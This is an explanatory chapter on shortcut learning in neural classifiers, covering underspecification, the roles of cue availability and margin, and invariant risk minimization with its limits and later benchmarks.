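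"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested deep networks by retraining the same pipeline many times and changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 reached 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, with a spread of only 0.11 points. The paper then used stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out score doesn't cover. It reports evidence of underspecification in every application it studied: ordinary images, medical images, language and health records. Pipelines that differed only in the seed could produce predictors with different shortcuts.

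This is good evidence that held-out accuracy doesn't determine important parts of a classifier's behaviour. It doesn't show that training favours surface cues, because an arbitrary selection among features would sometimes include the intended one.

### Which data would settle it

Underdetermination can persist in a large data set, because ruling out the wrong rule depends on which examples the set contains, not only on how many.

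More stones from the same auction house don't help distinguish the colour rule from the density rule if its catalogues contain no exceptions, because the two rules would agree on a million such stones just as they agree on a thousand. Even if one stone in a thousand is an exception, a collection of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Similarly, more precise case counts from the first weeks of an epidemic would give a better estimate of the growth rate but leave $\beta$ and $D$ as uncertain as before. Clinical measurements of how long patients stay infectious would help, as would case counts from later in the epidemic.

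The useful examples are those that the rival rules classify differently, such as white jadeite and green nephrite. Even one accurately labelled white jadeite shows that the colour rule isn't perfect. It doesn't show that the density rule is right, because "sort by colour, except for this stone" also fits, and a large network can memorize exceptions. For any finite set of examples, some rule fits them all and goes wrong elsewhere. More varied data can rule out the rivals that matter in practice, but choosing among the remaining rules still requires a bias. Some correction methods instead keep several rules that fit and postpone the choice.

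More data of the same kind will, if anything, make a structural failure worse. A million mounted stones would provide overwhelming evidence that, in that collection, colour predicts the mineral better than the faulty density readings do. More accurate weighing, or a collection in which colour and mineral are unrelated, would change the result.

The objection is right that we can often obtain the missing information. But because of the bias, training can still produce a classifier that relies on the cue even when the data set includes the exceptions.

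### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the training labels. In the invented collection of cows and camels, the background had a predictivity of 95 per cent. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input and use it. A learner that relied only on the statistics would ignore availability, so any effect of availability beyond what the statistics justify is a sign of bias.

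One way to isolate the bias is to make every cue equally predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, with an experiment modelled on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to examine how flexibly people change the rule they sort cards by. In the training images, cues such as colour, shape and size always varied together, so any one was enough to get every label right. The test images combined cues from different classes. For example, if all the small objects in training had been in class 1, all the triangles in class 2 and all the blue objects in class 3, the label a network gave to a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

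Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simple drawn shapes: a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet, and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). All three relied mainly on colour. Their accuracy was close to 100 per cent when scored against the colour of the test images. For the feed-forward network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues was about a third, as expected from guessing among three classes. The ResNet also picked up some size, shape and orientation. When colour was left out of the cues, the networks relied mainly on size. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten runs with different random starting settings.

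On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This result is less clear-cut, because none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

When one cue is much easier to use than another, as colour is compared with shape, nearly every training run produces a model that relies on the easier one. The seed matters more when neither cue is much easier. The consistency across random starts is therefore compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues.

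Scimeca and colleagues use simplicity to explain the order in which networks adopt cues. A rule's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more settings of a typical network produce simple rules than complex ones, so a search through the settings is much more likely to find a simple rule. Their estimates of the cues' complexity matched this order. They also found that the loss tended to be flatter around solutions based on the favoured cues, so small changes to the settings raised the loss less.

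The length of a program depends on the programming language, so I expect Goodman would be unimpressed by an appeal to simplicity alone. That objection has some force. But the explanation only requires networks to have a fixed "language" in which colour has a short description, not that simplicity be a guide to truth, and the experiments support the existence of such a language.

Equal predictivity is a special case, and a harder test is whether an easy cue can beat a more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set both properties separately. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers: $z_s$ for the surface cue and $z_c$ for the intended feature. The sign of each number agrees with the label with a chosen probability, which is its predictivity. They then mixed the two numbers into an input of 100 values:

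$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of equal length, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the surface cue more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

Some use of the surface cue can be justified when both features are imperfect predictors. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. With 3,200 training examples and both features at 90 per cent predictivity, networks relied more on the more available feature. When the surface cue was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. In one set of runs, where the surface cue was 64 times as strong in the input and had a predictivity of 85 per cent,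 deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones.

The availability bias doesn't require a deep network. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce the bias. The functions tested were ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and tanh, which squashes large values. A proof for very wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions, also shows that ReLU networks have the bias and linear networks don't.

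A version of the experiment with images suggests why classifiers often use backgrounds as shortcuts. Each image contained a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two features, and a feature was more available when its shape covered a larger area. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. Similarly, a classifier may rely on grass to recognise cows because grass usually covers more of a photograph than the cow does.

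### How a less predictive cue wins

Availability is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that should be easy because the intended feature perfectly determines the label, a linear classifier can use it, and the surface cue is sometimes wrong. Training still produced classifiers that relied on the cue.

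In the simplest version of the problem, it looks impossible for training to settle on the surface cue. Each photograph has two numbers, one for the animal ($+1$ for a cow, $-1$ for a camel) and one for the background ($+1$ for grass, $-1$ for sand), so the photographs occupy the four corners of a square. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training with the usual losses tends in the long run towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. For the four corners, that boundary ignores the background, however rare cows on sand may be.

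Some cows are harder to recognize than others, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that this variation leads classifiers to rely on the background. A classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger number of examples, probably because a larger collection includes harder cases. The many cows on grass will therefore tend to include harder cases than the few cows on sand.

Suppose the least recognizable cow on grass scores 0.5 on the animal number, the least recognizable cow on sand scores 1, and the camels mirror the cows. A rule that uses only the animal has a margin of 0.5. The widest-margin rule is instead to answer "cow" when

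$$\tfrac{4}{3} \times \text{animal} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{background} > 0,$$

which has a margin of about 0.73. Both rules classify every training photograph correctly. But a new cow on sand with an animal score of 0.2 gets a total of about $-0.07$ from the second rule, which calls it a camel. The background helps with the hard cases on grass, and the cows on sand are clear enough to survive the penalty.

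Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and prove bounds on it. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify all the training examples by a fixed margin using only the intended feature, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the minority alone, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. Under their assumptions, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the surface cue satisfies

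$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole collection, the upper bound is zero and the classifier doesn't depend on the cue. As the minority shrinks, the lower bound approaches 1, and reversing the cue alone then turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Their second account concerns the path of training. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so each has about the same influence on the step. In the four-corner problem, if the background agrees with the animal in a proportion $p$ of the photographs, the first step moves the background weight in proportion to $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. With $p = 0.95$, this is 0.9, compared with 1 for the animal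 weight. Later steps should remove the background weight, but they shrink as the examples become well classified and their losses fall. The ratio of the background weight to the animal weight falls roughly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the ratio therefore requires squaring the time, for example going from a thousand steps to a million.

To test this second effect separately, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced data set and copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying examples doesn't move the widest-margin boundary, because it adds no harder cases. But networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the surface cue, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs. Adding data can therefore make the problem worse when the extra examples contain no new information.

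### A theorem about what training learns first

The proofs by Nagarajan and colleagues cover linear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a small nonlinear network through training. The inputs have $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two coordinates differ and $-1$ if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The third coordinate is the surface cue, which equals the label except in a fraction $q$ of the examples. The other coordinates are noise.

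The theorem assumes the following:

- The network has two layers with ReLU units, and training adjusts both layers together.
- Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at each step.
- The learning rate and the random starting weights are small, the hidden layer is wide enough, and the batches are large, all within stated limits that depend on $d$.
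- The exceptions are very rare: $q$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so their share goes to zero as $d$ grows.

Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows, the trained network is right on almost all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on almost all examples where it doesn't. The result holds at a training length of order $\log(d)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Earlier work showed that this is long enough for such a network to learn XOR when there is no surface cue.

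In the proof, neither of the first two coordinates predicts the label alone, so the XOR rule changes the weights very little at the start of training. The third coordinate, the surface cue, does predict the label alone, and its weight grows exponentially from early on. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples have almost no loss left, which removes most of the pressure to learn anything else, and the XOR feature then grows very slowly.

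The requirement on $q$ matters, because in simulations with 100 coordinates and more frequent exceptions, the network did learn XOR and eventually classified both groups correctly. It also kept the surface cue, in separate hidden units. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not have a full proof for this case, but in their idealized calculation for one unit, the XOR feature grows at the rate $2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is about 0.40 when exceptions make up 10 per cent of the data and 0.09 when they make up 1 per cent. How long the shortcut lasts may therefore depend heavily on how common exceptions are in the data.

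### Is the margin to blame?

If the pull towards wide margins were the main cause of shortcuts, controlling the margin should remove them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues took this approach in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reports that Puli and colleagues identified the margin as a main cause of shortcuts in linear networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and penalized large outputs so that training would not maximize the margin.

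Lim and colleagues argue that the margin can't be the only cause. They prove that, for a linear network, making this penalty very strong gives the same decision boundary as training with squared error, which doesn't maximize margins. That boundary can still depend mostly on the surface cue.

Lim and colleagues analysed training with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel can be split into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number $\lambda_i$ called its eigenvalue. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the remaining error along pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. They modelled the data as clusters, such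 as cows on grass and cows on sand, and showed that in a linear network the patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the clusters are otherwise comparable, so the network learns those patterns first.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. When the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on the pattern for a cluster with share $\pi_k$ of the data has the size

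$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average spread within clusters. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster holding 47.5 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one holding 2.5 per cent gets 0.024, a ratio of about 13. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The imbalance nearly disappears when the members of each cluster are almost identical.

This helps to explain why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed a small spread, found no availability bias in their theory of linear networks. So linear networks too can rely on a surface cue when one combination of cue and label dominates the data and the examples with that combination vary.

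The evidence from realistic images is weaker. On photographs of birds and of celebrities, Lim and colleagues found that the leading patterns of a pretrained ResNet-18 matched a "shortcut label" more closely than the true label. But they had chosen the shortcut label by looking at the network's predictions, which matched it only slightly better than they matched the true label (about 83 against 82 per cent for the birds). The network's starting weights also mattered. On a task of telling cats from dogs, where fur colour correlated with species, an untrained ResNet-18 came to depend on colour, while one already trained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, depended more on the animal.

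One of their experiments goes against the idea that networks always learn the surface cue first. They shrank the birds in the landbird and waterbird photographs by 40 per cent and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Early in training, its answers approached the true labels faster than the labels implied by the background. Yet its final answers on the test photographs were closer to the background labels.

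Lim and colleagues trace this to a second shortcut. Landbirds made up about 78 per cent of the training photographs, and the network began by calling every bird a landbird. That answer matches the true label 78 per cent of the time but the background only about 75 per cent, because some landbirds appear over water. The network's apparent early progress on the true label therefore came mostly from giving the most common answer. Anyone who looked for the surface cue among the things this network learned fastest would have missed the background.

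## Invariant risk minimization

ERM trains on a pooled collection that does not record which country each photograph came from, or which hospital each scan came from. Those origins can help to choose between rules that fit the pooled examples equally well. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of one country's cow photographs and in 90 per cent of another's. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries but more reliably in one, whereas a cow's shape should be equally reliable in both.

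In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this difference into a training method. They point out that developers usually destroy the evidence of it by shuffling their data. The handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead separates data collected under different conditions into environments and favours features whose link with the label is the same in all of them.

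### Testing sets of variables

The idea builds on invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced. They consider a target $Y$ and a list of measured variables $X_1, \dots, X_p$, observed in several environments $e$. They assume that for some set $S^*$ of the variables

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

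where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The variables themselves may change in any way. The direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as the environments arise from interventions on other variables and not on $Y$ itself. A set that leaves out a direct cause, or replaces it with a more remote one, may not.

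The method tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relationship with $Y$ in all the environments, and keeps the subsets that pass. With high probability, the set of direct causes should be one of these, so a variable that appears in every remaining subset is probably a direct cause. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene (YMR321C) varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity (YPL273W), the difference was no longer significant.

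An investigator doesn't need to know how the environments differ. But if the environments are all alike, many subsets of variables can pass the test with no variable in common, and then the method identifies no causes.

Testing every subset of variables doesn't work for photographs. The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give about a million, and a small colour photograph has 150,528 numbers. A deeper problem is that pixels aren't meaningful variables. The same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next, and no pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things photographed, so a method for images has to compute suitable variables from the pixels before it can test whether they are stable.

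### The same final rule in every environment

IRM therefore splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a final rule $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is optimal in every environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the risk, or average loss, in environment $e$, and $\bar{w} \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then the candidate rule $\bar{w}$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition holds exactly when the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment where those features occur. Grass fails this condition in the two-country example because a photograph with grass is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other.

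Invariance alone isn't enough, since a representation that discards everything can also satisfy the condition. The IRM objective therefore minimizes the total risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ and treats invariance as a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ is optimal on top of } \Phi \text{ in each training environment.}$$

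Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Each $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear rule depends on which inputs it may use.

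| Inputs used | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone keeps the same coefficient when $\sigma^2$ changes. With both inputs, the best rule puts most of the weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise with a variance of only 1. As $\sigma^2$ grows, $X_1$ predicts $Y$ less accurately and the weight shifts further towards $X_2$.

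The invariant rule has an average squared error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while the best rules that use both inputs have errors of about 0.91 and 0.95. Ignoring $X_2$ helps only if the relationship between $Y$ and $X_2$ may change later. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, the two-input rule from the first environment gives predictions of about 909,000, while the rule that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected. ERM is the better choice for someone who is sure that no such change will happen.

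Several older approaches also fail on this small problem. Invariant causal prediction requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment, and here its variance doubles. Some methods for adapting to new data look for features with the same distribution in every environment, which rules out $X_1$, the feature they should keep. Minimizing the risk in the worst training environment doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the risks in the training environments.

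### A penalty for gradient descent

The constraint is hard to use in training, because checking a representation means finding the best final rule separately in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, and call the practical version IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

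Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy rule, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the prediction. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly. When it is zero and the loss is convex, no other multiplier would do better in that environment. The penalty is the squared size of this gradient, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ordinary ERM.

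For the three-variable problem, we can work out the penalty by hand. Take the prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient is then

$$\sigma^2 \big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + b^2.$$

This is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The rule with $a = 0$ always predicts zero and has twice the error of the rule with $a = 1$, so the risk term favours $a = 1$, which is the invariant rule. By contrast, the joint rule from the first environment has a gradient of 0 in that environment but about $-0.83$ in the second. With two environments and a large enough $\lambda$, IRMv1 therefore gets as close as we like to the invariant rule.

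### Coloured digits

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a data set called Colored MNIST, in which colour is a better guide to the label than the digit is. They made it in four steps:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour code equal to the final label, then flip it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
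4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A classifier that reads every digit correctly is right for 75 per cent of the images in all three environments. One that uses only colour is right for 80 and 90 per cent in the two training environments, but for 10 per cent in the test environment. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports the following accuracies for small neural networks trained ten times with each method.

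| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50% | 50% |
| Best invariant model (hypothetical) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |

The ERM network learned to classify by colour. Its training accuracy is a little above the 85 per cent that colour gives on average over two equal environments, probably because the network memorized some of the flipped labels. The IRM network came within about six points of the accuracy of a network trained on images without colour, though its training did not specify that colour was the cue.

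However, the comparison favoured IRM in one respect. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that IRM's training settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. Choosing settings this way is impossible when the test environment is truly new. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 random choices of settings and squared error as the loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM at test. But when they picked the network with the best IRMv1 score on the training environments, it did notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs zero. So the method can find a good classifier for this problem, but the training data may not be enough to identify it among the candidates.

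### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but the theory suggests that this is unusual. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem for linear problems, in which the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable hidden variables. It depends on the number of input dimensions, $d$, and the rank of the representation, $r$, which is roughly the number of independent features it keeps. A representation that is invariant in about $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied environments is invariant in all of them. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 100$, that is 910 environments. The researchers call the theorem pessimistic because their experiments needed far fewer, and they couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

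Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input is a mixture of two kinds of feature:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same average and spread in every environment, while the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have averages and spreads that vary. If the inputs are a linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$, the data are unlimited and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, the best solution to the IRM objective is the optimal invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer environments and the averages of $z_e$ in them are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the IRM constraint, uses the environmental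 features and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

Changes in unstable features can cancel out. Suppose photographs from two countries have two background features, grass and cloud, each with a noise variance of 1. For cows, the averages are 3 for grass and 1 for cloud in the first country, and 1 and 3 in the second. Camels have the same averages with the sign reversed. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries, so one final rule based on the sum is optimal in both.

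Suppose the animal gives a stable feature with an average of 1 and the same noise. A classifier that uses only the animal is then right for 84 per cent of the photographs, and one that uses only the backgrounds is right for 99.8 per cent. Both satisfy the constraint, but the background classifier has the lower risk. In a third country, where cows average $-1$ on both backgrounds, the background classifier is right for only 8 per cent. Adding that country to the training data would rule it out, because the sum of the two background features would no longer be related to the label in the same way in every country. But each further unstable feature allows new combinations, and real photographs may well have hundreds of unstable features.

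Kamath and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by assuming that inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that each environment's probabilities depend on a parameter through an analytic function. The values of such a function over a small range determine its values everywhere. Almost any two distinct environments are then enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping would look stable in two environments only by an unlikely coincidence. Rosenfeld's features are continuous, so there are infinitely many ways to combine them, and one of these combinations always cancels the differences between environments if there are too few of them.

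IRM can fail more severely with nonlinear representations, because they can treat different parts of the input space differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features near the training environments, but uses all the features everywhere else, as the ERM solution would. With 100 environmental features, the region near the training environments can contain all but about four in a million of the training examples, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every example falls outside that region, and the classifier gives the same answers as ERM. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the classifier is wrong on nearly all the test examples.

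The proof shows that bad solutions exist and score well, but not that gradient descent finds them. Kamath and colleagues add that it relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets a representation effectively memorize them. They also cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap a good deal. Still, the result removes the guarantee in the case where IRM is supposed to help, when the test data are unlike the training data. A nearly perfect training score is then only weak evidence that the classifier will do well on the test data.

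### When rescaling is not enough

The obstacles described so far affect the IRM objective itself or a close approximation to it. Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with IRMv1, which can fail even with unlimited data and any number of environments.

Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. $X_1$ stands for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour, and each equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) except when it flips. This time the digit is the better guide. It flips with probability 0.1 in every environment, while the colour flips with probability 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test. The table gives the losses (half the squared error) of four predictors. "Rescaling condition" means the predictor with the lowest training loss among those with an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero. IRMv1 approaches this predictor as $\lambda$ grows.

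| Predictor | Training, colour flips 20% | Training, colour flips 25% | Test, colour flips 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full objective produces a predictor that ignores colour, as intended. Its training loss is slightly higher, but its loss doesn't change at test. The rescaling condition allows a predictor that depends on colour even more than the ERM predictor does.

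The penalty doesn't rule out this predictor because it depends on only one average in each environment. When digit and colour both indicate $+1$, the predictor outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so it is overconfident. When the digit indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$, it outputs 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so it is underconfident. These errors cancel exactly in both environments, and multiplying all the outputs by a single number can't correct them. The full IRM constraint would rule out the predictor, because the average label for a given output differs between the environments.

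Adding training environments doesn't help in this case, because the same predictor still comes out best as long as the colour flips less than 28 per cent of the time in each. But this affects only the predictors' confidence. The digit determines the sign of every trained predictor in the table, so they all give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90 per cent of the time at test. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM at test.

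Finite data also cause trouble, because every correlation in a sample differs slightly from its true value, so usually no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by slightly changing the flip probabilities in three environments, for example from 0.25 and 0.1 to 0.245 and 0.105. The only predictor that then satisfied the rescaling condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ can avoid this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

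Even the full objective can select the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two invariant predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and one with a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, although the first is safer when $\theta$ can be positive.

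### The comparison with ordinary training

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, then tested such methods on a range of image collections. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced their benchmark, DomainBed, and compared nine methods under the same conditions. ERM matched the state of the art, and its results exceeded all the figures reported in earlier papers.

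The benchmark also showed how much accuracy depends on model selection, the choice among networks trained with different settings. ERM's average accuracy in unseen environments was 67.0 per cent when networks were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, 63.8 per cent when they were chosen by leaving out one training environment at a time, and 68.9 per cent when they were chosen using data from the test environment. This gap of five points, with no change of method, is large enough to account for many reported improvements, so it is hard to trust comparisons in which the new method was tuned better than ERM.

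DomainBed doesn't refute the idea behind IRM, because a benchmark can test that idea only if the link between a cue and the label changes across its environments. If the environments differ mainly in style or image quality, IRM has little to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues had already given reasons to expect ERM to do well on many ordinary tasks. When people label pictures by looking at them, the input causes the label, so the relationship between them may already be stable. And if some available classifier makes no errors in any environment, training to zero error across enough environments can find it without IRM's penalty.

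The result is discouraging, though, for someone choosing a training method. IRM adds a setting to tune and is harder to optimize, but it gave no reliable gain on these collections.

### Changing what has to be equal

Most proposed repairs change the quantity that must match across environments. Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes the variance of the risks across training environments, so that the classifier does about equally well in each. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly defines an invariant-risk predictor as one whose risk is the same in all environments, and relates EQRM to REx. If such a predictor exists and other assumptions hold, EQRM converges to the one with the lowest risk as its parameter $\alpha$ approaches 1. Under further conditions, this is the causal predictor.

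The three-variable problem shows that such conditions are necessary. The invariant rule has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because $Y$ itself is noisier in the second. The rules that rely on $X_2$ have almost equal risks in the two environments, so a penalty on unequal risks would favour the wrong rule. Equal risk makes sense when the task is equally hard everywhere, which would not be true of hospitals with better and worse scanners.

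These changes also do not solve the problem of too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results, for both linear and nonlinear problems, apply to REx and several other variants. A variant can still be easier to train. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes IRMv1 as the most widely adopted version of IRM but finds REx more stable in practice.

### When nobody has labelled the environments

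All these methods need data that is already sorted into environments, but many data sets come without environment labels. Recovering the environments from the examples alone is impossible without further assumptions, because the same pooled data can come from different sets of environments that support opposite conclusions.

Suppose two features, A and B, each agree with the label in 80 per cent of 1,000 examples. The table shows one way two batches of 500 could combine to give these totals.

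| | Both agree with the label | Only A agrees | Only B agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Second batch | 280 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| Whole pile | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |

Feature A agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in both batches, while feature B agrees 90 per cent of the time in the first and 70 per cent in the second. An invariance method would therefore keep A and discard B. If we swap the names of the two features, the batches change but the pooled data do not, and the method would keep B instead. So we cannot determine from the pooled data, however much we have, which pair of batches they came from.

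Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a data set follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which correlations are stable. Splitting by a recorded variable can produce real differences between the parts, but it can also create new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance one is looking for.

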